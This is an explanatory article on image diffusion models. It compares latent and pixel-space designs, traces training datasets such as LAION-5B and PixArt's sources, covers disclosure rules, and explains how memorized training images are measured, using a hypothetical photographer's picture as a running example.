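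The GenEval results below are shares of prompts that a model followed correctly. The last row adds higher-resolution training and fine-tuning on human preferences.

| Model | Overall | Counting | Position | Colors of two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| PixArt-α | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SDXL | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 18 blocks | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
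| Stable Diffusion 3, 38 blocks | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 38 blocks, further tuned | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Putting objects in the right place remained hard, and the extra tuning made it slightly worse. The captions also contributed to the gains, along with the network's design and size. When Esser and colleagues replaced half of the original captions with machine-written ones, the overall score of a 15-block model rose from 0.43 to 0.50, an increase as large as the difference between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-α.

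Larger models were also less affected by fast sampling. Cutting the number of steps from 50 to 5 lowered the match between picture and caption by 4.3% for a 15-block model and by 2.7% for the 38-block model.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5

Stability AI first released a smaller version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, to the public in June 2024. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, the company acknowledged that this model "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations". It released three replacements in October 2024. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 8.1 billion weights, and 3.5 Large Turbo is a version of it that needs only four steps to generate an image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 2.5 billion weights and uses a modified MM-DiT. It needs 9.9 GB of graphics memory, not counting the text encoders.

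All three normalize the queries and keys before comparing them. Esser and colleagues found that without this step, attention scores could grow uncontrollably during training on large pictures. Stability AI writes that it deliberately let pictures from the same prompt vary more between seeds, to keep a wider range of styles in the base models. The license allows free commercial use by anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue.

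### Components compared

SDXL, PixArt and Stable Diffusion 3 all denoise latents with a downsampling factor of 8 and keep the autoencoder and text encoders frozen while the denoising network trains. SDXL's two text encoders have 817 million weights in total, according to Podell and colleagues. The Stable Diffusion 3 column describes the largest model in Esser and colleagues' study.

| | SDXL | PixArt-α | PixArt-Σ | Stable Diffusion 3 |
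|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising in latents | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Autoencoder (frozen) | own, 4 channels | from Stable Diffusion 1, 4 channels | from SDXL, 4 channels | own, 16 channels |
| Text encoders (frozen) | two CLIP models | Flan-T5-XXL | Flan-T5-XXL | two CLIP models and T5-XXL |
| Text encoder weights | 0.8 billion | 4.3 billion | 4.3 billion | about 5.5 billion |
| Text tokens | 77 | 120 | 300 | 77 from CLIP, 77 from T5 |
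| Denoising network | U-Net | DiT | DiT, continued from PixArt-α | MM-DiT |
| Denoising network weights | 2.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 8 billion |
| How text enters | cross-attention | cross-attention | cross-attention | joint attention |
| What the network predicts | noise | noise | noise | velocity |
| Developer | Stability AI | Huawei-led team | Huawei-led team | Stability AI |

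## Why latent diffusion became the common design, and the return of pixel-space models

SDXL, PixArt and Stable Diffusion 3 changed almost every part of the original design but kept denoising latents, and many developers outside the Stable Diffusion family also built models that denoise latents. The usual explanation is that training on latents takes less compute, one autoencoder can serve many models, and Stable Diffusion's open weights let other people build on it. The evidence is strongest for the first reason, although a recent experiment suggests that the latents' smaller grid accounts for only part of the compute savings.

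### Cheaper training

Rombach and colleagues' small 2021 experiments favored latents. In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues, from Alibaba and three universities, published a much larger comparison. They trained two versions of Z-Image, Alibaba's text-to-image transformer with 6 billion weights, one on latents and one on pixels. Both versions used the same collection of more than 20 billion image-caption pairs, with the same batch size, learning rate, and increase in image resolution from 256 to 512 pixels.

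Both networks also processed the same number of tokens, each covering 16×16 pixels, so attention took the same amount of compute in both. But each token started as 64 numbers in the latent version and 768 in the pixel version.

The latent model scored higher throughout training on both GenEval and DPG-Bench, a test with long, detailed prompts. It also produced recognizable objects and sensible layouts much earlier. The pixel model kept improving but didn't catch up within the same computing budget, though it might have with more training.

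The two transformers did the same amount of computation per picture, so the smaller grid can't explain this lead. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder has already done part of the learning. It has removed repetition between neighboring pixels and much of the fine variation, whereas a pixel model has to learn these regularities while also learning what a kiosk looks like.

### Shared autoencoders and open weights

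Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, uses one autoencoder for its whole FLUX.2 series. In *flux2_vae*, the developer ostris quotes the company's description of it as the foundation for all FLUX.2 networks and notes that its Apache 2.0 license lets others reuse it. Black Forest Labs also offers a smaller decoder that works with every open FLUX.2 model, so one improvement can benefit all of them. Other companies' models can also reuse an autoencoder, as Z-Image does with the one from the first FLUX generation.

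Reusing a trained autoencoder is convenient, but that probably wasn't the deciding reason latent diffusion became common. The autoencoder took only about a tenth of the training computation for Rombach and colleagues' best ImageNet model. Developers also keep replacing autoencoders, as Stability AI did for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, even though each replacement breaks compatibility with earlier models.

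Open weights mattered more for the spread of Stable Diffusion itself, because outsiders could adapt it. Three methods became especially common:

- DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of one subject, such as a particular dog, and ties the subject to a rare word.
- LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices, which users can share as a compact file.
- ControlNet adds a trainable copy of part of the network, which lets a sketch, pose or depth map steer the layout.

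None of these methods requires an autoencoder, and the developer of a pixel-space model can publish its weights too. Latents helped indirectly by making the model light enough for home computers. Developers still cater to people who adapt models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a version for fine-tuning, with LoRA support in two popular programs from the first day.

### Latents in the models of 2025 and 2026

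Jiang and colleagues call latent diffusion the de facto standard for large text-to-image systems, including FLUX.2, Z-Image, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0. The original Qwen-Image, from 2025, is also a latent model. These systems differ in their text encoders and transformers, but they all still use an autoencoder, even though most of the other components used in 2022 have been replaced.

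Figures on use are scarcer. movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) cites a June case study in which Black Forest Labs counted more than 51 million FLUX pictures on the creative platform Envato, about a quarter of all pictures generated there. FLUX 3 came out in July, so those pictures came from earlier, latent versions. The company also names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the platforms that build on its models. These are the vendor's own figures, and they show that latent diffusion is in wide commercial use, but not that customers chose FLUX because of its latent design.

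The newest releases are harder to classify as latent or pixel-space models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) describes a "multimodal flow matching model" that learns from images, video and audio together. Flow matching, the family of methods that includes rectified flow, works on both latents and pixels, so the description doesn't show which FLUX 3 uses. FLUX 3 Image Klein, the version with 5.6 billion weights released in October, has an optional step called pixel restoration, which keeps the unedited parts of a picture exactly as they were. Such a step would be useful with a lossy autoencoder, but a pixel-space model can also alter those parts. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), published on December 3, presents the company's latest model, whose weights companies can license. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1, which has 7 billion weights, in September, according to the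 news site gen-ai.news (2026).

OpenAI, Google and Midjourney don't publish the full architecture of their current image generators. When OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, *OpenAI发布图像生成模型Images2.6* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 财经网, reported that the model was 50% faster and more consistent across edits, but many designs could produce those improvements. Google's Nano Banana models are also closed. Any estimate of latent diffusion's share of all generated pictures is therefore very uncertain.

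Nvidia's first image generator, released in November 2026, still uses a decoder but generates images without diffusion. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*, compares it to a language model because it produces a picture one token at a time. A separate decoder then turns the tokens into pixels, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026).

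### The case against latents

Even a very good diffusion model cannot recover detail that the encoder discards. This is particularly annoying in editing, where the user already has a sharp original. In *PixelDiT*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) replaced a bicycle with a motorcycle in a street photograph. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX made the swap but garbled the small lettering on the wall behind the motorcycle. Encoding and decoding the photograph without editing it also damaged the lettering, so the autoencoder was at least partly responsible.

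Newer autoencoders reconstruct images more accurately, though. *Lossless Latent Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a PSNR of 34.3 for the FLUX.2 autoencoder, or a typical error of about 5 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Podell and colleagues' measurements imply an error of about 17 for Stable Diffusion 1, although on different pictures.

Decoding also takes time, and its share of the total grows as the diffusion model gets faster. The FLUX decoder takes 92 milliseconds, less than half a percent of the 20 seconds that the full Z-Image needs for a picture. Alibaba trained a version called Z-Image-Turbo to need far fewer passes through the denoising network. It took 0.95 seconds when Jiang and colleagues ran it with four passes, and the same decoder would account for about a tenth of that.

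A subtler objection is that the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images faithfully, but the diffusion model needs latents that are easy to predict. Xu and colleagues trained the same diffusion transformer on the latents of several autoencoders, using ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels and no guidance.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction PSNR (higher is better) | FID of generated pictures (lower is better) |
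|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 34.33 | 10.18 |
| VTP-L | 26.85 | 5.87 |
| RAE | 18.82 | 4.25 |

The ranking by FID is the exact reverse of the ranking by reconstruction. RAE, which takes its encoder from a network pre-trained to recognize what is in an image, reconstructs worst and has the best FID. FID gives little weight to small errors, and RAE would be a poor choice for preserving details such as a price list in a window. Still, improving reconstruction alone clearly isn't enough to improve the generated images.

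Latents don't have to lose anything, either. Xu and colleagues kept the FLUX.2 latent and added the residual, meaning whatever the round trip had lost:

r = x − D(E(x))

The residual r is the difference between the original picture and the decoded one, so adding it to the decoded picture restores the original exactly. When the network had to generate the latent and the raw residual together, FID (lower is better) rose from 10.18 to 52.31. Multiplying the residual by 0.01 before training lowered it to 11.66. At that scale, noise hides the residual until almost the end of generation, so most of generation can go toward the latent. The same transformer trained on plain pixels had an FID of 104.29.

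This combined representation holds more numbers than the picture, so its advantage over plain pixels can't come from compression. This fits Jiang and colleagues' idea that the autoencoder helps by organizing the information.

### How pixel-space models manage without an autoencoder

A 1024×1024 image has about a million pixels. If each pixel were a token, every attention layer would make roughly 1.1 trillion comparisons. With patches of 16×16 pixels, each layer makes 16.8 million, as in a typical latent model, but the network has to handle the 768 numbers in each patch as one unit and tends to lose fine texture.

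*DiP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem by training an ordinary DiT on a single photograph. The model got the layout and colors right but left the details blurry, even though it had nothing else to learn. DiP adds a small convolutional U-Net at the end of the transformer. For each patch, the U-Net takes the transformer's output and the noisy pixels, and fills in the texture. It increases the number of weights by only 0.3%.

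On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, DiP reached an FID of 1.79, compared with 2.27 for the largest latent DiT. DiP took 0.92 seconds per picture and the DiT took 2.09, because DiP used 100 sampling steps and the DiT used 250. Each step took about 9 milliseconds for DiP and 8 for the DiT, so DiP roughly matched the latent model's speed per step. It was also much faster than Dhariwal and Nichol's pixel-space model, which took 15.8 seconds per picture.

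PixelDiT goes further and keeps a vector of 16 numbers for every pixel. One transformer works on 16×16 patches and determines the overall content, and a second, much shallower one refines the pixels. Before each of its attention layers, the second transformer compresses the 256 pixel vectors in a patch into one token, then expands them again afterwards. Residual connections preserve the detail by carrying the pixel vectors around the compression. Without this compression, one pass at 256 by 256 pixels would take 82,247 billion operations instead of 311 billion.

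The patch transformer also sets a separate scale and shift for every pixel, whereas an ordinary DiT applies the same ones everywhere. After 80 passes over ImageNet, a plain pixel-space DiT with updated components had an FID of 8.53. Adding the pixel transformer lowered it to 3.50, and the separate scales and shifts lowered it further to 2.36.

Yu and colleagues also trained a text-to-image version and compared it with latent models at about 1024 by 1024 pixels, timing them on one A100.

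| Model | Weights | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | 0.6 billion | 0.54 | 80.5 | 0.40 |
| SDXL | 2.6 billion | 0.55 | 74.7 | 0.15 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.67 | 84.0 | 0.04 |
| PixelDiT | 1.3 billion | 0.74 | 83.5 | 0.33 |

These models trained on different pictures and captions, so the table can't isolate the effect of dropping the autoencoder. PixelDiT's training also used a frozen image-recognition network to guide its internal features. But the table does show that a pixel-space model can now be competitive in both quality and speed.

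*HiDream-O1-Image* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drops the separate text encoder as well. Its 8-billion-weight version starts from Qwen3-VL, a language model that can already interpret images. The model processes words and noisy pixel patches in one sequence, and its last layer outputs clean patches. It still uses a separate image encoder for reference pictures when editing, and another language model first rewrites the user's prompt. Cai and colleagues report results equal to or better than those of the 27-billion-weight Qwen-Image. They also built a version with more than 200 billion weights.

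HiDream-O1-Image is good evidence that pixel-space training works at a large scale. It doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding that models learn faster in latent space, because Cai and colleagues started from a network that had already been trained extensively and had no matching latent-space model to compare it with.

Its network predicts the clean picture rather than the noise or the velocity. Real pictures follow regular patterns, while noise varies freely in all 768 numbers of a patch. In their survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting the clean picture exploits these patterns and speeds up training considerably. This choice isn't essential, since DiP predicts noise and PixelDiT predicts velocity.

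### Converting a latent model to pixels

Pixel training started slowly, so Jiang and colleagues tried doing the compute-heavy part of training on latents and then switching to pixels. They loaded the trained Z-Image transformer, replaced its input and output layers, and continued training all the weights on pixels. This version learned far faster than one that started from random weights.

Training this stage only on real pictures was slow. Pictures generated by the original Z-Image worked much better, presumably because they already matched what the network had learned. Pictures from a FLUX.2 model helped less. But Z-Image's pictures also passed on its faults, such as malformed letters. An equal mix of real and generated pictures gave the best results.

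Jiang and colleagues also switched to predicting the clean picture and added DiP's detail network. They then had to adjust the noise. Averaging over a block of 8×8 pixels, the area behind one latent position, shrinks random noise by a factor of 8, so noise of the usual strength hides less of a pixel picture than of a latent. They added a factor γ to the straight-line formula:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · γ · ε

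The averaging argument suggests a γ of 8, but 2 worked best, with a GenEval score of 0.75 compared with 0.73 at 8 and 0.68 at 1. The argument was only a starting point because a latent isn't simply an average of pixels.

Finally, they enlarged the patches from 16×16 to 32×32 pixels, which cuts a 1024×1024 image from 4,096 tokens to 1,024. Training with the larger patches from the start left visible flaws, so they trained with the smaller ones first. Each new patch consists of four old ones, so they initialized the new input layer with four copies of the old weights, each multiplied by ½. Adding four independent values of similar size roughly doubles their spread, and the ½ cancels this. Patches of 64×64 pixels damaged the details again.

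They applied the recipe to Z-Image and FLUX.2 klein, a smaller FLUX.2 model, and made four-pass versions of both. The last column shows results on a test of writing long passages of text in a picture.

| Model | Works on | Passes | Seconds per picture | GenEval | Long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | latents | 100 | 20.12 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Z-Image, converted | pixels | 100 | 4.56 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
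| Z-Image-Turbo | latents | 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Z-Image, converted | pixels | 4 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| FLUX.2 klein base | latents | 100 | 20.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.2 klein base, converted | pixels | 100 | 6.38 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| FLUX.2 klein | latents | 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| FLUX.2 klein, converted | pixels | 4 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The converted models were 3.18 to 4.75 times as fast as the originals, with similar overall quality. Very little of the speedup came from removing the autoencoder. Switching Z-Image to pixels made it only 1.10 times as fast, and the larger patches brought the total to 4.41 times. The latent models in the table process four times as many tokens as the converted models. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which latent models lost quality when compressed that far, so the practical advantage of pixel-space models may be that they tolerate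 larger patches.

Better training pictures may explain FLUX.2 klein's jump on the long-text test just as well as the switch to pixels does. The real pictures in the conversion recipe came from a selected set that Alibaba uses to fine-tune Z-Image, so they were probably new to FLUX.2 klein but not to Z-Image. Z-Image hardly improved on this test, although it should have gained just as much from losing its autoencoder.

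### Is a converted model still a latent diffusion model?

Judging by how it runs, the converted Z-Image is a pixel-space model, and Jiang and colleagues call it one. It has no encoder or decoder, it removes noise from pixels, and its loss compares pixels. The limits of an autoencoder therefore no longer apply to it directly.

However, the model was trained mostly on latents. It learned what things look like from the latents of a huge captioned collection, and the old decoder produced half of the pictures used in the conversion stage. If Ines's photograph of the kiosk was in that collection, she would have to test the converted model for it with pixels, without an encoder, but whatever the network retained of her picture could date from the latent stage. The label "pixel-space model with latent pre-training" is clumsy, but it describes both how the model works and where its knowledge came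 from.

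## Which images the models were trained on

The training images of the oldest Stable Diffusion models are fairly easy to trace because the developers named public datasets. Most later developers gave less detail. Podell and colleagues criticize commercial image generators for their lack of transparency, but write only that they trained SDXL on "an internal dataset".

In the table, "appeal" means a program scored each picture for visual appeal and dropped those with low scores. "Partly" means outsiders can search a revised version of the dataset, with the limits described below.

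| Model | Training images | Number | Known filters | Can an outsider search them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion text model (2021) | LAION-400M | 400 million | match with caption | partly |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 | LAION-5B's English part, then smaller selections | 2.3 billion at first, later about 600 million | match with caption, size, appeal, watermarks | partly |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | selection from LAION-5B | not stated | match with caption, adult content, size, appeal | partly |
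| SDXL | internal dataset | not stated | not stated | no |
| PixArt-α | ImageNet, SAM, JourneyDB and an internal set | 25 million | appeal, in the last stage | 15 million of them |
| PixArt-Σ | internal set from the internet | 33 million, plus PixArt-α's | size, appeal | only part of PixArt-α's |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | public and synthetic data | 1 billion (Medium version) | adult content, appeal, near-duplicates | no |
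| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | public and synthetic data | not stated | "filtered", without details | no |

The first row covers only one of the models that Rombach and colleagues described in 2021. They trained others on ImageNet, on two collections of faces, and on photographs of churches and bedrooms. The 1 billion figure for Stable Diffusion 3 comes from Stability AI's model card for the Medium version, which also lists 30 million attractive pictures and 3 million preference examples for fine-tuning.

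The Decoder, a news site, says SDXL was trained on 100 million images but gives no source for the number. If that is right, the first 600,000 training steps covered the whole set about 12 times.

### From web pages to LAION-5B

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how LAION built the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a new snapshot of billions of web pages about once a month, and then did the following:

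1. They searched the pages' code for images with alt text, the description that a screen reader reads aloud, and detected its language.
2. They downloaded each image from its original address.
3. They dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with images that looked malicious, too large or redundant.
4. They used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to check whether the text matched the image, and dropped poor matches.

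For the last step, CLIP turns the image into a vector u and the text into a vector v. The match is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION required at least 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for other languages. Even a good caption often scores only around 0.3, and this step removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. The remaining 5.85 billion pairs include 2.32 billion in English, which LAION calls laion2B-en.

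If Ines typed "Kiosk at Varnes, low tide" under her photograph but left the alt text empty, LAION's program would have skipped it. If a travel site reposted the photograph with the alt text "Blue kiosk in a harbor", the program could still have added that copy to the dataset. The travel site's text might also get a higher CLIP score than Ines's caption, since CLIP's training data may never have mentioned a small town called Varnes.

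Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter out illegal images, but they only tagged other potentially offensive ones, leaving each user to decide what to exclude. Their classifier flagged about 175 million images, or 3%, as sexual or pornographic. They recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without carefully studying the resulting models.

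### What a list of links leaves out

For each image-text pair, LAION-5B lists the image's web address, the text, the height and width, the CLIP similarity, and scores for adult content and watermarks. It doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original sites.

If Ines deleted her photograph in May, a company that downloaded the images in March would have it and one that downloaded them in June would not, though both could truthfully name LAION-5B as their source. She could also have put a different picture at the same address. The recorded dimensions would reveal the change only if the new picture were a different size. To know exactly which images a company used, an outsider would need the company's own copy or its download records.

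Even a successful download doesn't guarantee that the model trained on the image. According to CompVis, the first phase of Stable Diffusion 1.1 used laion2B-en. That phase processed 485 million examples, which covered at most 21% of the English pairs. The next 194,000 steps used 170 million images at least 1,024 pixels on each side, and processed each one more than twice on average. Ines's photograph was therefore much more likely to be used if her blog hosted a large version.

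The versions also differ in their final training data. For version 1.2, CompVis used "laion-improved-aesthetics", a selection with limits on image size, predicted appeal and watermarks. The model card on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists a newer selection for version 1.4, "laion-aesthetics v2 5+", in which LAION counted about 600 million pairs. Version 1.4 processed about 461 million examples from this selection, and version 1.5 about 1.2 billion. A given picture therefore had a good chance of being missed in version 1.4's last phase but probably came up about twice in version 1.5's.

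Version 2.0's strict filter against adult images used a LAION classifier that scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be explicit. Stability AI set the cutoff at 0.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. Hugging Face's 2.1 card lists the looser cutoff as 0.98. A beach photograph with a score of 0.3 would have been excluded from version 2.0 but eligible for 2.1.

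This filter targets sexual content, not violence. In the copy of the 2.1 card in Microsoft's model catalog, Stability AI acknowledges that LAION-5B contains adult, violent and sexual images and says the filter only partly addresses this.

### Abuse images and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He checked links with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognizes known abuse images even after small changes, and searched for similar entries. He identified 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true number may have been higher, because PhotoDNA can't check an image that has disappeared from the web or recognize one that isn't in its database.

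LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, after comparing the dataset's links with lists from child-protection organizations, including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 from Thiel's report. LAION thought many of them were probably already dead. A second version also leaves out most other sexual content.

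Removing the links had no effect on models already trained on the images. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless the models' developers had added safeguards. Runway's original repository is now deprecated, but the mirror that hosts the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* still offers the model.

The withdrawal also made the older models harder to check. Someone with an old copy of the list could still search its links and captions, but downloading the images to rebuild the training set would risk including abuse material. Re-LAION-5B is a safer substitute. If Ines finds her photograph's address there, it was very likely in LAION-5B too, and she can use the listed size and scores to estimate which Stable Diffusion versions could have trained on the photograph.

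She learns less if she doesn't find it, because Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5 billion pairs, some 300 million fewer than the original. Very few of the missing pairs were abuse links. A repost could also be listed under an address and caption she doesn't know.

### What PixArt trained on directly

Chen and colleagues avoided LAION for PixArt-α because they found that it consisted mostly of simple product pictures from shopping sites. They list three groups of images:

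- 1 million ImageNet photographs, which taught the network what pictures look like in general.
- 10 million photographs from SAM, a dataset that Meta released for training programs to outline objects.
- 14 million attractive pictures for the last stage, of which 10 million came from an internal collection and 4 million from JourneyDB.

Outsiders can look through the ImageNet, SAM and JourneyDB pictures, which make up 15 million of the 25 million. The PixArt team also published its captions for the SAM photographs on Hugging Face. But if Ines's photograph was in the internal collection, she cannot look it up.

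PixArt-Σ is less open. Chen and colleagues describe its main dataset as 33 million images from the internet but don't name the sites. They also collected 8 million photographs at 4K resolution and kept the 2 million or so that a program rated most attractive. The OSAI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, lists the training data as internal and apparently undisclosed.

Each picture in PixArt-Σ's dataset was used far less often in training than those in PixArt-α's. Chen, Ge and colleagues list 88,000 steps of 1,024 images on the full set of 33 million in *Supplement material of PixArt-Σ*. That is fewer than three uses per picture on average, compared with about 170 for PixArt-α's SAM photographs and 90 for its attractive pictures. At higher resolutions, PixArt-Σ's training didn't complete one pass through the data. The main 1024-pixel stage used 1.9 million examples from a set of 18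 million.

PixArt-Σ started from PixArt-α's weights, so a SAM photograph could have influenced it more than a picture from its own dataset, although later training may have weakened that influence.

### Indirect influences

A model can also learn from pictures outside its training set. PixArt's autoencoders, captions and synthetic images all depended on other image collections.

PixArt-α uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which was trained on OpenImages. PixArt-Σ uses SDXL's autoencoder, but Podell and colleagues don't name the images it was trained on. In both cases, the training images mainly affect how well the autoencoder preserves colors, faces and textures.

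PixArt's text encoder, Flan-T5, was trained only on text, so no photograph could have influenced PixArt through it. The Stable Diffusion models use CLIP encoders, which were trained on images paired with text. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million pairs that it has never published. LAION trained the larger OpenCLIP encoder in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 on its own English pairs. Ines's photograph could therefore have influenced SDXL's text encoder even if Stability AI left it out of the internal dataset. The influence would be faint, since the encoder outputs vectors for words rather than pictures, but the encoder might connect "Varnes" with blue tiles.

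OpenAI's private image-caption pairs also affected every model trained on LAION, because LAION used a CLIP model trained on those pairs to decide which captions matched their images.

Machine-written captions are another route. The SAM photographs had no captions, so the PixArt-α team used LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, to write them. LLaVA uses a CLIP network to process pictures. When Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA a LAION picture captioned "2018 Kawasaki Jet Ski Ultra 310LX in Unionville, Virginia", it wrote several sentences about a smiling man on a green and white jet ski but left out the place and the jet ski's model.

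The same pattern appears across the 14 million pictures that the PixArt-Σ team analyzed. LLaVA's captions averaged 98 words, compared with 25 for the originals. But 187,000 different nouns appeared more than ten times each in the originals, and only 28,000 did in LLaVA's captions. If a company replaced Ines's caption with a description of a blue-tiled building beside the water, its model could learn the photograph without learning to connect it with Varnes. Typing her original caption would then be a poor way to look for the photograph.

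LLaVA also described things that weren't there. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) notes many such errors in the SAM captions and limited variety in the pictures. For PixArt-Σ, Chen and colleagues switched to Share-Captioner, which was trained on descriptions that OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote, some of them for LAION pictures. They used its captions 60% of the time and the original ones 40%. Stability AI used an even mix for Stable Diffusion 3, partly because a captioning model may not recognize everything in a picture. Both mixes keep some original captions, so a name like "Varnes" may still appear in the training text.

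Finally, PixArt-α was trained partly on another generator's output. *JourneyDB* (2023) is a collection of pictures that people made with Midjourney, with about 4.5 million in its training set. These make up 29% of the pictures in PixArt-α's last training stage and 16% of its whole dataset. Midjourney hasn't published its training data. If its model had memorized Ines's photograph and reproduced it for a user, the copy could have ended up in JourneyDB and then in PixArt-α's training data without the PixArt team ever collecting the original.

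PixArt-Σ inherited some of this influence if the weights it started from had already been trained on JourneyDB's Midjourney pictures. It may have trained on those pictures again, because Chen and colleagues describe the 33 million images as an expansion of the earlier 14 million and don't say whether they removed the Midjourney pictures first.

### What developers now have to disclose

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-weight models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, providers name large public datasets, describe licensed and synthetic data, and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content. Large companies have to list the top 10% of domains, while smaller ones can list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

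Outsiders would learn much more about SDXL from such a summary than from the words "internal dataset." But it probably wouldn't help Ines directly, since a personal blog is unlikely to be among the largest sources and the template doesn't require a list of individual images.

The rule covers only some image generators. The Commission's guidelines generally count a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion operations per second at the usual precision, so PixArt-α's 753 A100-days come to at most about 2 × 10²², well below the threshold. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.7 × 10²³ for Stable Diffusion 1, but chips rarely run at more than half their maximum speed, so that model is probably below the threshold too.

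All the models in the table came out before August 2025, and the Act gives providers of models released before then until August 2027 to publish a summary. So Stability AI isn't late with a summary for SDXL or Stable Diffusion 3.5, even if those models are above the threshold. The makers of newer generators such as FLUX 3 and Qwen-Image-2.1 get no such delay if their models are above the threshold and they offer them in the EU. It is unclear how fully those makers have complied.

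California has required developers to post a summary of their training data since January 2026. The law covers generative systems released since January 2022 that are available to Californians, so it reaches further back than the EU's rule. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Developers don't have to make the data searchable.

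Some developers voluntarily publish such details. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports that 98% of its 220 million training samples are real images and that more than 90% have no caption. Synthetic pictures appear only in fine-tuning, mainly to teach the model to draw text. But the paper says only that the images came from web sources and curated collections, so Ines still couldn't find out whether her photograph was among them.

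## Training images the models can reproduce

Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly. Researchers have confirmed this for a few hundred images out of hundreds of millions. Most of the known cases are images that appear many times in the training data, partly because researchers checked those first. The count also depends on how closely an output must match a training image to be considered a copy.

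### How close a copy has to be

Nasr and colleagues compare two pictures pixel by pixel:

distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are matching values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. An output counts as a copy if it is within 0.15 of a training image. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality 50 changes it by about 0.02.

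Suppose a model produces four pictures that resemble Ines's photograph of the kiosk.

| Output | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Her photograph with slight errors everywhere | √(0.02²) | 0.02 |
| Her photograph, evenly brighter by 0.1 | √(0.1²) | 0.10 |
| Her photograph with a different boat filling a fifth of the frame, where values are off by 0.5 | √(0.2 × 0.5²) | 0.22 |
| The kiosk from another angle, with values off by 0.35 | √(0.35²) | 0.35 |

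A threshold of 0.05 finds one copy, 0.15 finds two and 0.25 finds three. The third picture reproduces four-fifths of her photograph perfectly, but the 0.15 threshold misses it. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) calls such largely intact copies "template verbatims" and finds that newer systems still produced them, even some whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

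Pixel distance can also produce false matches. When Nasr and colleagues tested models trained on the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, nearly all the matches within a distance of 0.05 were blue skies and green landscapes, which look alike anyway. They therefore checked whether the nearest training image was unusually close compared with the next 50 or so. One output was 0.06 from its nearest training image but didn't count as a copy, because it was about as close to many others. Another counted at 0.07 because almost all the others were more than 0.2 away.

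Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use a similar rule that compares the nearest training image with the second nearest. The rule works if every training image is different. If four hundred travel sites have reposted Ines's photograph, the two nearest images are practically the same, and the rule could miss a generated copy with even slight errors. Buchanan and colleagues note that all such measures are heuristic and that researchers disagree about how well they work.

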